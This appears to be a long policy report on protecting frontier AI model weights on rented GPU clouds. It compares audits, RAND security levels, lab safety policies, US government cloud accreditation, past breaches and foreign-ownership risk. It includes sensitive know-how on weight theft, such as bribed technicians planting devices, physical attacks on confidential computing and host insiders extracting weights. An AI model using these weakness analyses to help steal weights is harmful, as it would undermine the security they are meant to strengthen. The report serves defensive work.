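- Auditors usually test samples. In the earlier example of a 100,000-GPU cluster, technicians open servers about 8,800 times a year. If auditors look at 25 of those visits, they have about a 0.3 percent chance of picking the one on which a bribed technician planted a device. They would probably find a genuine ticket for it, too.

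A clean Type 2 report is decent evidence that a provider can stop an OC1 attacker. It is weaker evidence for OC2, because auditors mostly check whether a provider follows its own rules. A provider that promises monthly patching and does it may pass while missing RAND's 21-day limit for SL2. For OC3, auditors may confirm that the provider checked its technicians' backgrounds, but they don't test whether a technician would take a bribe. The audits don't test defenses against OC4 or OC5 attackers.

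Many providers also hire penetration testers, who attack systems with permission. A few testers working for a few weeks resemble an OC2 attacker or a small OC3 group. OpenAI argued in May 2024 that standards such as SOC 2 would still apply to AI infrastructure, but that AI-specific audits would also be needed.

### How providers divide the responsibility

CoreWeave aligns its security program with both standards and requires the companies that host its data centers to follow them throughout their contracts. This partly makes up for audits that don't cover those companies. But a company can align with a standard without being certified, so a customer should ask for the auditors' reports and check which sites they cover.

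CoreWeave describes fenced, unmarked buildings with guards around the clock, biometric entry, locked cabinets and a camera at every access point. These physical measures would probably satisfy RAND's SL2 requirement for guards and restricted entry. CoreWeave also hires outside firms to run regular penetration tests. It doesn't mention the hourly sweeps for intruders that RAND wants at SL3. A camera at the door also can't show which server a technician opened.

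CoreWeave's shared responsibility model makes CoreWeave responsible for the building, hardware inventory, network, operating system and drivers, and the customer responsible for access policies, encryption, backups and disaster recovery. CoreWeave's storage encrypts data anyway, but under this division a lab that wants to keep CoreWeave's administrators from accessing its checkpoints has to protect them itself.

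The public model fits a managed service better than the bare metal that frontier labs rent, where they install their own operating systems. A frontier lab's contract presumably divides the work differently, but such contracts aren't public. The model also omits management controllers and the firmware in network processors, two of the main ways a provider could reach a tenant's weights, and it doesn't cover attacks by CoreWeave employees.

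Amazon similarly takes responsibility for security "of" the cloud and leaves security "in" the cloud to the customer. It also promises that its own staff have no means of reading the memory of a customer's virtual servers. It put this promise in its service terms and published a 2023 review of the design by the security firm NCC Group. A design review can't rule out a physical attack, but a lab could still ask a neocloud for the same kind of promise, since it explicitly covers access by the provider's own staff.

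### What the AI companies have committed to

Anthropic publishes every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so its commitments are easy to trace. The policy uses Anthropic's own AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025. Under its ASL-3 Security Standard, the company aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

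The attackers in scope were hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with state-level resources. Version 2.2 also excluded all "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Before that, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats the reasons for the change, which were that few employees were capable of theft and that the main danger at that level was many people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from tricking the model than from stealing it.

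Eight days after the change, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures, which included an early form of limit on outbound bandwidth. But ASL-3 is narrower than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders as well placed as a senior researcher.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says the old version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. The new one separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under Version 3.4, Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is only a recommendation for models that could replace scarce weapons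 experts or automate AI research. Anthropic promises to delay development to meet the recommendations if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, and to match its competitors' protections if they all have strong ones.

For models that automate AI research, that recommendation covers thieves backed by the most capable states. But RAND designed SL4 to stop those states' standard operations, not the top-priority operations that such a model could well attract. The policy also suggests that developers under a credible safety regime needn't treat each other as threats to their weights. Developers could therefore stop counting a host that also builds frontier models, such as SpaceX or Google, as a potential attacker, even though it has better physical access than almost anyone else.

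Other labs' policies offer even less guidance to a neocloud tenant. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's levels, from SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. It also presents them as recommendations for the whole industry, and Google's adoption may depend on what others do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires a "High" standard of security for models with dangerous capabilities and gives examples of controls, but doesn't tie the standard to RAND's levels.

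| Policy | Attackers it covers | Position on SL4 | Hosts and their staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Most criminals, corporate spies and untargeted state attacks; not sophisticated insiders | Not mentioned in the ASL-3 standard | Disputed |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No list for its own plan; keeps the ASL-3 protections | Recommended for the industry | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Depends on the RAND level | Recommended for the industry | No separate rule; Google mostly trains in its own data centers |
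| OpenAI, April 2025 | No classes of attacker | Doesn't use RAND's levels | No separate rule |

Anthropic has come closest to setting a public goal for its hosts in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of aims it will grade itself on but doesn't treat as firm commitments. In October 2026 it added data center physical security and platform security to a list of planned improvements, because its data center construction and bare-metal deployments were growing. It aims to achieve a "strong majority" of the whole list by July 1, 2027, but has published no details of the two new areas. Anthropic also thinks its AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, before that deadline.

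#### An estimate of where the labs stand

None of these policies states a company's current RAND level. In *Security*, a talk on May 30, 2025, Thiergart (2025), a lead author of the SL5 draft, estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work and that some labs were much further behind. She cautioned that this was her own estimate and "not publicly stated anywhere".

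As co-leader of a group of about 40 people from across the industry, she was well placed to make the estimate, but the group campaigns for SL5 and so has some reason to stress how far the labs have to go. The estimate covers the labs but not their hosts, and it is a year and a half old. She said researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, for example, and the labs may have stopped that since.

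### The dispute over Anthropic's hosts

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that weights are at most as secure as the company that hosts them. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. The argument concerned hyperscalers and models in public use, but much of it carries over to training on a neocloud. It runs as follows:

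1. Version 2.2 commits Anthropic to withstand corporate espionage teams, and the policy makes no exception for teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. Those three companies run Claude in many ordinary data centers.
3. If a senior executive at one of them approved a theft, its team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running machine.
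5. Anthropic therefore isn't protected against a group it promised to withstand.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, but said he couldn't discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, he later added by email that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from partners or that their executives would approve it.

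#### Who counts as an insider

The first step depends on the word "insider", which the policy didn't clearly define. Habryka thought it meant people who work for Anthropic. Karnofsky pointed to a broader definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and later said he associated sophisticated insiders with authorized access to the weights. The policy itself instead referred to access to *systems that process* the weights. The table shows what each reading implies for a host's staff.

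| Who can be a sophisticated insider | Host's technician | Team backed by a host's executive |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own people | In scope | In scope |
| Anyone with access to systems that process the weights | Excluded | Excluded |
| Anyone authorized to access the weights | In scope | In scope, unless the executive counts as authorized |

Habryka estimated that a definition covering people at the hosts would include 2,000 to 3,000 of them, while readers of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at partners had authorized access. Both could be right, because a technician can open a server without being authorized to see what is on it.

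RAND's report mostly uses "insider" to mean a company's own employees, as Habryka noted, but it separately requires suppliers to be as secure as the AI company. So a lab can't meet SL3 by defining its host's technicians as insiders and excluding them.

#### The other steps

The second step is mostly sound. Channel Insider's *Anthropic’s AI Push Signals Major Shift for Channel Partners* confirms that Claude runs on all three clouds. Habryka inferred the number of data centers from the regions where customers can use Claude. That number may be too high, because a cloud can forward requests from one region to servers in another. It's also unclear how ordinary the data centers are. But the argument requires only one site with weak enough protection.

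The third step is plausible but unproven. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof records of who touched the servers, and Anthropic hasn't said whether it does. A theft would need several employees to stay quiet, and discovery would be a huge scandal. Habryka estimated a roughly 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. This low estimate doesn't settle the question, because the policy promised protection against these attackers whether or not they were likely to try.

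Evidence for the fourth step has grown stronger. The laboratory attacks on Intel and AMD servers show that someone with physical access and control of the host software can defeat the hardware protections meant to keep an operator out. A cloud company has both on many of its servers. Nobody has published an equivalent attack on Google's or Amazon's own AI chips, which also run Claude. But a tenant using those chips would want protection from Google or Amazon, the same companies that make them.

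The conclusion follows if insiders are only Anthropic's own people, and probably if they are people with authorized access. It fails if insiders include everyone who can reach the machines. Anthropic could also argue that protection against "most attackers" doesn't have to cover an unusually well-placed one. So the evidence doesn't establish a breach. But however insiders are defined, a host determined to take a model's weights is very hard to stop while the model is running, which is Habryka's underlying point.

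#### What happened to the policy

Karnofsky wrote that he would push for the next version to clarify the point. The February 2026 rewrite instead dropped the detailed list of attackers. Anthropic now uses ASLs only to describe protections it already has, because it found lists of required controls for future models too rigid. Version 3.4 doesn't specify whether a host's employee is an insider. It requires the officer responsible for the policy to review major contracts, which could include hosting contracts, for consistency with the policy.

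The old disagreement would be sharper for training on a neocloud. Habryka's scenario required an executive at a large company to risk the company's reputation. At a small provider with weak controls, a single technician or administrator might be enough, and such a person was in scope under two of the three readings. Anthropic's list of planned ASL-3 controls, still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), mainly covers its own staff, code and accounts. The list includes fake weights as bait for intruders, two-person approval for access to the real weights, and audits of cloud settings, but no vetting of a host's employees.

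### The November 2026 delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the delay of at least six weeks is mainly meant to better secure the model's weights and improve alignment. He adds that no security incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the delay.

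Anthropic's pretraining delay is stronger evidence of intent than a policy document, because it sets Anthropic back when competing US labs are, by Amodei's account, rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment projects. Amodei acknowledged that the next generation of models required a higher standard of security and alignment than Anthropic had at the time.

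The paragraph on the delay includes no RAND level, class of attacker or host, so it is hard to tell whether the improvements reach the provider's side of a rented cluster. Six weeks would be enough to tighten access rules, take control of encryption keys, install a bandwidth limit or get live copies of a provider's door logs, but not to build a shielded hall or obtain chips that withstand physical attack. If pretraining starts in January, the new weights will exist about five months before the July 2027 target for the improvements in Anthropic's roadmap.

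### How far documents can support a claim to a level

Companies' documents are most convincing where they admit a weakness, since a company has little reason to invent one. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its retired aims, describes a prototype of the company's main workflows under extreme security, including isolated networks. Anthropic built it without matching physical security because it prioritized other work. It also listed a study of confidential computing for all its model development as a possible project, but didn't choose it for the first round. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, although by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. These admissions are enough to conclude that Anthropic's main training environment was not at SL5 in October.

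Favorable statements are harder to use. Clinton's assurance about cloud environments is some evidence, because he knows the facts and Anthropic would look bad if it were false, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic's policy provides for a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers procedures, not whether the protections work. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information. Otherwise, a review is required only if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, requests one, and that review can be private.

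A lab could use documents to make a reasonable case for SL2. It would need a Type 2 report that covers the actual site and its landlord, and a recent penetration test from inside a customer's account, because tests of live neoclouds have found serious faults despite general assurances. For SL3, the documents would also have to treat the host's staff as potential attackers and include results from an outside team that tried to recruit or impersonate them. No such document is public for a frontier training cluster on a neocloud.

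At SL4 and SL5, a company's own paperwork proves almost nothing, because the attackers include intelligence agencies whose methods neither the lab nor its auditors fully know. A claim to meet these levels would be credible only if inspectors who know those methods could enter the building and check, as they do when the US government approves a cloud for classified work.

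## FedRAMP High and classified clouds as precedent

Since 2011 the US government has approved privately run clouds at levels that now range from routine unclassified data to Top Secret intelligence. Higher levels restrict who may work on the machines, what the machines may connect to and who inspects them. Amazon and Microsoft operate at every level, while CoreWeave says it is still preparing to enter the federal market.

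### What changes at each level

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, covers unclassified data. Its Low, Moderate and High baselines are lists of required security measures, called controls, from NIST's SP 800-53 catalog. One control requires locking an account after repeated failed logins. FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* counts 156 controls for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High, which agencies use when a breach could be catastrophic. An accredited outside assessor tests the provider, and each agency then decides whether to use the service.

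The Defense Department adds its own Impact Levels. IL4 covers sensitive unclassified data, IL5 covers the most sensitive unclassified data and unclassified national security systems, and IL6 covers information classified up to Secret. IL4 and IL5 add a few dozen controls to FedRAMP's, and IL6 adds a further set for classified systems. A FedRAMP High provider doesn't get these levels automatically. Cloudflare's *Serving the most critical missions* announces the company's High certification and says the company is still pursuing IL4.

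No Impact Level covers Top Secret data, for which the intelligence agencies set their own rules. The table simplifies the requirements, which have exceptions.

| Level | Provider's staff | Separation | Network | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Moderate and High | The provider screens them; no citizenship rule | Software keeps customers apart | Internet | An agency or FedRAMP, after an outside assessment |
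| IL4 | US citizens, nationals or permanent residents with government background checks | Stronger software separation | The military's unclassified network, through a monitored gateway | Defense Department |
| IL5 | Same as IL4 | Hardware separate from nonfederal customers', or an approved equivalent | Same as IL4 | Defense Department |
| IL6 | US citizens with Secret clearances | Hardware separate from all unclassified systems, in a cleared facility | The military's Secret network; no internet | Defense Department, which also clears the company and site |
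| Top Secret region | People with top-secret clearances | Accredited secure rooms | Isolated intelligence networks | Intelligence agencies |

FedRAMP relies on commercial encryption that has passed a federal testing program, but at IL6 and above, traffic that leaves a protected building needs encryption that the NSA has approved for classified data.

The step from IL5 to IL6 matters most for model weights. Below IL6, a provider's engineers can manage servers remotely, and Microsoft had engineers in China help maintain Defense Department systems under US supervision. At IL6, the provider needs administrators with security clearances on the isolated network, and new software has to enter through controlled transfers.

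#### New labels since July 2026

FedRAMP is replacing Low, Moderate and High with Classes B, C and D, and has added an entry level, Class A. A provider can apply for Class A with a SOC 2 Type 2 report, according to FedRAMP (2026). A neocloud could therefore soon advertise itself as "FedRAMP Certified" based on an audit whose scope it chose. An AI company should ask which class the certificate is for.

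The rules behind the labels are also looser in places. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that providers now set most of the values that FedRAMP used to set. FedRAMP expects federally tested encryption only for sensitive data and no longer assumes that all federal data is sensitive. The document also stresses that a certification is not a "blanket risk acceptance" for the whole government. Other changes are stricter. Providers now have to look for all kinds of weaknesses instead of mostly running monthly scans.

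RAND's SL4 benchmark, which requires controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, predates these changes. A contract that uses this wording should specify the older list of 410 controls. Otherwise, a provider could meet it with weaker settings than RAND intended.

A new FedRAMP program called 20x is meant to speed up certification. Providers show measured results instead of writing long descriptions, and they no longer need a federal agency to sponsor them, a requirement the audit firm Schellman calls one of the biggest barriers to entry. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that 20x had certified no providers at Class D, the equivalent of High, by early November. FedRAMP plans to offer Class D formally in early 2027 and will stop accepting new certifications under the old process on June 11, 2027. A neocloud that wants High or its equivalent has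 to finish the old process by then or be among the first through the new one.

### How the CIA got an Amazon region

The first Top Secret cloud region run by a hyperscaler began with a CIA contract. In early 2013 the agency chose Amazon to build a cloud for the US intelligence agencies, for up to $600 million over up to ten years. IBM protested the award, and a federal court ruled for Amazon that October. The region opened in the summer of 2014, about a year and a half after the award.

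Amazon built and ran a Top Secret version of its commercial cloud on government premises, with cleared staff and no internet connection. Agencies paid for what they used. Amazon opened a region for Secret data in 2017 and a second Top Secret region in 2021, and Microsoft also built regions at both levels.

This is a good precedent for the division of labor at a hardened site. A private company supplied the technology and the operators, while the customer controlled the building and decided who could enter. It resembles a lab-run site, except that the provider's employees ran the machines, which they could do because the government had investigated them itself.

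The original contract was tiny by the standards of frontier training. If the CIA had spent all $60 million a year on GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour, it could have rented about 2,300 GPUs around the clock. Anthropic's June 2026 deal with SpaceX covered about 325,000 GPUs. The CIA was buying ordinary computing and storage, so this comparison only gives a sense of scale.

Later projects come closer to the AI case. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had spent 18 months preparing an isolated cloud where intelligence agencies could use GPT-4. The work included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. The model could answer questions about classified files but didn't learn from them. The project is therefore a precedent for keeping a leading model's weights on an isolated network, but not for training a model there.

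In November 2025, Amazon announced a much larger plan to invest up to $50 billion in adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and high-performance computing for the US government, with construction due to start in 2026. The plan covers its Top Secret and Secret regions as well as GovCloud, which handles unclassified data and connects to the internet. Amazon didn't say how much capacity each would get, so the classified part may be far smaller than a gigawatt.

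### Where neoclouds stand

CoreWeave has the most visible federal plans of any neocloud. In October 2025, it announced that it intended to enter the US government market and would pursue FedRAMP (CoreWeave, 2025). It also advertised for a "founding member" of a new federal compliance team. In early December 2026, CoreWeave still wrote on its page for federal customers that it "plans to enter the federal market" and claimed no authorization there.

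In July 2026 the company announced a more ambitious plan with Leidos, a large defense contractor, to offer its AI cloud, including for training, in data centers with government accreditation for the most sensitive intelligence (CoreWeave, 2026). Leidos will support the accreditation, run cyber operations and connect the cloud to the agencies' own systems. The announcement doesn't name a site, an opening date or a signed government contract, and CoreWeave says the design and amount of computing will depend partly on federal appropriations.

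Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, argues that the constraint is clearance rather than chips. This fits the partnership, in which Leidos supplies the government experience that CoreWeave lacks. The classified cloud would not automatically make CoreWeave's commercial customers safer, because it would have its own buildings and staff, and OpenAI's training runs would stay where they are. CoreWeave would still learn how to run an isolated site, which few neoclouds know how to do.

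The evidence on other neoclouds is thinner:

- Spheron, which competes in the same market, wrote in mid-2026 that no neocloud had an active FedRAMP authorization.
- In October 2025 Vultr, a cloud company that also rents GPUs, described a "roadmap" toward Moderate authorization. The same month, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Vultr had just completed a multi-year journey to FedRAMP compliance. A company can comply with the rules before anyone authorizes it, so both statements may be true, but neither shows that Vultr had an authorization.
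- The home page of FedRAMP's marketplace counted 557 certified services in November 2026. None of the roughly 70 recent additions it listed was a neocloud.
- SpaceX has launched classified satellites for years, so it has cleared staff and experience with secure sites. No public evidence suggests that either protects the data centers it rents to Anthropic.

The lack of an authorization doesn't prove that a neocloud is insecure, since a company that sells nothing to federal agencies has had little reason to spend money on the process. But without an authorization, no government-recognized assessor has publicly vouched for the clusters AI companies train on.

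AI companies' own certifications don't fill this gap. Will reports that ChatGPT has a Class C certification from the pilot phase of FedRAMP 20x and that Anthropic has started the process. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced in June that OpenAI models had approval in GovCloud at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5. Each approval covers only a defined service and the systems that run it, so a thief could try to steal a model's weights from the checkpoints on the cluster where OpenAI trained it instead of from GovCloud.

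### Failures at government-approved clouds

In May 2023 the Chinese hacking group Storm-0558 began reading US officials' email with login tokens forged with a stolen Microsoft signing key. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it in 2021. A separate flaw let tokens signed with it open business and government mailboxes as well. The group broke into mailboxes belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

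In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major incidents, blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys after a manual replacement caused an outage, and it had no alarm for keys that were too old. The company still didn't know how the intruders had obtained the key. The board also urged FedRAMP to re-examine older authorizations periodically and to conduct special reviews of approved services when necessary.

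The State Department noticed the intrusion about a month after it began, using a rule its own staff had written and detailed logs it paid extra for. Microsoft hadn't noticed. This supports the case for giving an AI company live copies of its provider's logs. According to Mondaq, FedRAMP proposed in 2026 that Class D providers report incidents within 15 minutes to an hour, but such a deadline can't help until somebody detects the intrusion.

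The case also shows the value of isolation. The forged tokens worked because the mailboxes accepted logins from the internet and trusted a system that served millions of unrelated accounts. An IL6 region can't be reached that way. An AI company could copy this isolation without government approval by not letting its provider's general login system control the training cluster.

A second case, the breach of the US Air Force's Cloud One, is too recent to support firm conclusions. Cloud One hosts military applications on top of commercial clouds. On November 27, 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (Stone and Satter, 2026) reported an intrusion that could expose tactical, personnel and logistics data. Staff discovered the breach within the previous month while upgrading the system, according to *Hackers reportedly infiltrated the Air Force's cloud systems*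 (Holt, 2026). Without the upgrade, they might have missed it for longer.

ThreatRoundup's *Air Force's Cloud One Breached, Joining a Week of Federal Hacks* (2026) adds that, according to one source, the attackers used a software flaw. The breach has stalled updates and the transfer of applications to the platform. Nobody has said publicly who was responsible, how far they got or whether they took any data. The flaw may have been in the Air Force's own software rather than in the commercial clouds underneath.

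The approval process can also fail without a break-in. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) found that FedRAMP approved a major Microsoft service that its own reviewers couldn't vouch for. For years, Microsoft did not fully explain how it protected sensitive information moving between its servers. If FedRAMP's reviewers couldn't get a full explanation from Microsoft, an AI company may struggle to get one from a neocloud whose GPUs are in high demand.

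All these cases involve systems that were connected to the internet or whose classification isn't in the reports. No breach of a hyperscaler's Secret or Top Secret region is publicly known. That is only weak evidence that the regions are secure, since the government would probably keep such a breach secret.

### How the government's levels compare with RAND's

The government sorts clouds by the sensitivity of the data they may hold and checks that required measures are in place, while RAND rates security by which attackers would probably fail. The next table is therefore an inference from the two sets of requirements, and it covers only what the host provides.

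| Government level | Closest RAND level for the host | What is still missing for the next RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Moderate | SL2 | Machines that no other organization uses; strong protection against the provider's staff |
| FedRAMP High | SL2 to SL3 | Dedicated machines; elite tests that focus on the weights |
| IL5 | SL3, if one tenant has the machines to itself | A sealed setup with few, hardware-limited connections |
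| IL6 | SL3, with parts of SL4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data; audited GPUs; chips that withstand physical attack |
| Top Secret region | Parts of SL4 and SL5 | The same SL4 measures; for SL5, weight enclaves and much stronger accelerators |

This report ranks FedRAMP High lower than its place in RAND's SL4 list might suggest, because RAND calls for it in addition to many other measures. The Microsoft case also shows that authorization isn't enough. Intruders working for a state, with the skills RAND expects at OC4 or above, got what they wanted from an approved provider.

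IL6 is not equivalent to SL5 either. Thiergart and colleagues treat it as a base, along with FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253, the government's guide to choosing controls for national security systems. IL6 provides cleared staff, a separate network and a secure building, but not the draft's outbound bandwidth limit or its accelerators that protect their own memory.

Classified networks are also used very differently from a weight enclave. They exist so that many cleared people can read and share documents, which means a cleared insider can copy them. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician with a top-secret clearance, took classified documents from such a network and shared them online in 2022 and 2023. A weight enclave has to let a training run read the weights thousands of times a day without letting any person read them, and the classified regions offer little experience with that.

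Classified clouds show that private companies can run isolated regions with cleared staff as a business for years while keeping the software current. An AI company therefore can't reasonably dismiss an isolated network as something only a government could operate. Microsoft's GPT-4 project shows that a company can also install a leading model on such a network.

It is much less certain that a neocloud could do the same at the size and speed of frontier training. Amazon needed about a year and a half for its first, comparatively small Top Secret region. CoreWeave added nearly 500 megawatts of active power in the second quarter of 2026, bringing its total to 1.5 gigawatts, according to The Energy Mag. A company growing that fast has to hire technicians faster than the government usually clears them. Amazon's planned expansion will be a better test, but its success would show only what one of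 the world's richest companies can do with 12 years of experience in classified work.

An AI company may find the government's role as customer harder to replace than its money. Anthropic's largest compute contracts are each worth many times what the CIA agreed to pay Amazon. But the CIA could also arrange security clearances, certified encryption equipment and accredited rooms, which an AI company can't buy. If CoreWeave opens its planned classified cloud, it could assign some cleared employees to a private lab's cluster, but the government wouldn't do clearance investigations of new hires for purely private work.

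## Foreign ownership, engineers abroad and the reach of national law

Before the US government clears a company for classified work, it checks whether foreign interests could influence the company. An AI company choosing a neocloud needs to make a similar check, which involves three separate questions:

- Who owns and finances the provider?
- Where do the engineers who run its machines work?
- Which governments can order it to act?

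A cloud company, its owners, its machines and its engineers can be in different countries. Nscale, for instance, is a British company whose largest shareholder is Norwegian, and Anthropic's machines will be in West Virginia. Nscale's engineers could work in any of these countries or elsewhere.

### Owners and lenders

A large shareholder in a cloud provider can help choose the directors, who choose the executives, who hire the head of security, although owning shares doesn't itself give access to the provider's systems. A director may also see site plans and customer contracts. Lenders have influence whenever the provider needs more money, and after a default they may be able to take the servers, including any drives that hold checkpoints.

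Nscale is an example of how quickly ownership can change. Aker (2026), a Norwegian investment company, said in a March stock-exchange notice that it expected its stake to rise from 9.3 percent to 27.3 percent of Nscale's share capital, or 23.9 percent counting shares that Nscale may still have to issue. Aker's chief executive is vice chair of Nscale's board. Nscale (2026) listed the Chinese computer maker Lenovo among investors in the same funding round. A small stake without a board seat would give Lenovo little influence, but the stake would matter more if Lenovo also supplied the servers.

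Nvidia holds more than 5 percent of Nscale in non-voting shares, according to a summary of Nscale's stock-market filing (杨, 2026, *AI数据中心公司Nscale公开递交美股IPO申请，英伟达持股超5%*). Nscale has also issued $3.1 billion in notes that can convert into shares, at least $1 billion of them intended for Nvidia (Deutscher, 2026, *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*). By November it had $5.52 billion in debt (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing*). The lenders to its Norwegian site include Eksfin, the Norwegian state's export credit agency (Nscale, 2026). An ownership check from the day Anthropic signed its six-year contract could soon be out of date, though none of this suggests wrongdoing.

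Nebius used to be the Dutch parent company of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. In July 2024 it finished selling the Russian businesses to a group of Russian investors for about $5.4 billion and kept several international businesses, including its AI cloud. Nebius' *Form 20-F* (2025) calls July 2024 the company's "real starting point" and names Accel, Nvidia and Orbis as investors in a $700 million funding round in December 2024.

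The sale removed the Russian businesses, but a careful customer would still ask who controls Nebius now. The filing lists about 200 million Class A shares and 36 million Class B shares. Each Class B share carries ten votes, so Class B holders had about 64 percent of the votes with 15 percent of the shares. The customer should also ask whether any code, accounts or suppliers remain from Yandex. Some staff may have relatives in Russia whom the authorities could pressure, but any provider should address that risk by vetting individuals, and it doesn't show that Nebius is under Russian influence.

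Nvidia also invested $2 billion in CoreWeave in January 2026, announced an investment of the same amount in Nebius in March, and has an option on up to 30 million shares in IREN, a data center company founded in Australia, as Prior reported. These stakes may influence which chips the providers buy. They matter less for weight security, because Nvidia already designs the chips and writes their firmware, which gives it a much better way to reach the weights than owning shares does.

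Abu Dhabi's G42 is hard to separate from the state because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. G42 is building a large data center in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala is also an investor in Crusoe, a US company that builds data centers in Texas. The Emirati authorities can send police into the Abu Dhabi site, but not into Crusoe's sites in Texas.

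| Provider | Home country | Main AI sites | What a customer should ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | United States | United States and Europe | What can lenders do with the servers after a default? |
| Nebius | Netherlands | Europe and United States | Who controls the Class B votes, and what remains from Yandex? |
| Nscale | United Kingdom | Norway, Portugal and Ireland; US sites planned | What can Aker's director see, and who may become a large shareholder? |
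| IREN | Founded in Australia | Canada and Texas | Can staff in Australia administer the North American machines? |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | United Arab Emirates | Could the company refuse a request from its own government? |

### How the US government tests for foreign control

The US test is called foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified contracts. The power counts even if nobody has ever used it.

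The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency runs the test for most companies that do classified work. The company fills in a form about foreign holders of 5 percent or more of any class of its shares, foreign directors, foreign debts and large foreign customers, among other things. Answering "yes" to a question doesn't disqualify the company. Officials weigh all the circumstances, including the foreign country's record of espionage against the United States, and then choose a remedy.

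| Foreign investor's position | Usual remedy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake, no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board formally shuts the investor out of classified information |
| Minority stake with a board seat | Security control agreement | Cleared US citizens on the board oversee security without the investor's director |
| Control of the company | Special security agreement | Similar, with more independent directors; the most sensitive secrets may need extra government approval |
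| Control of the company, stricter option | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens vote the owner's shares, and the owner keeps few rights beyond the profits |

These remedies make foreign ownership manageable. The US arm of Britain's BAE Systems, for example, has done classified work under a special security agreement for years. Nscale would have to report Aker's stake, its Norwegian lenders and its foreign directors. Those directors include former British deputy prime minister Nick Clegg, according to *Nscale Global Holdings Limited* from Companies House, the UK company register. Nscale could still set up a US subsidiary and ask for one of the stricter agreements.

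A company can't request a FOCI review just to reassure a private customer, because it needs a sponsor that has classified work for it. An AI company can copy parts of the FOCI remedies into a contract, such as a security committee that excludes the foreign investor's director, but it can't search intelligence files to find out who is behind an offshore fund.

### Microsoft's engineers in China

A provider with American owners and data centers can still give engineers in another country a way into its systems. In July 2025 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data at Impact Levels 4 and 5. The engineers didn't meet the citizenship and residency rules for those levels, so Microsoft had Americans with security clearances, called digital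 escorts, enter the engineers' commands for them.

1. An engineer in China took on a repair request.
2. An escort in the United States picked it up, and the two met on a video call.
3. The engineer briefly explained the job and sent the commands.
4. The escort pasted them into the government's system.

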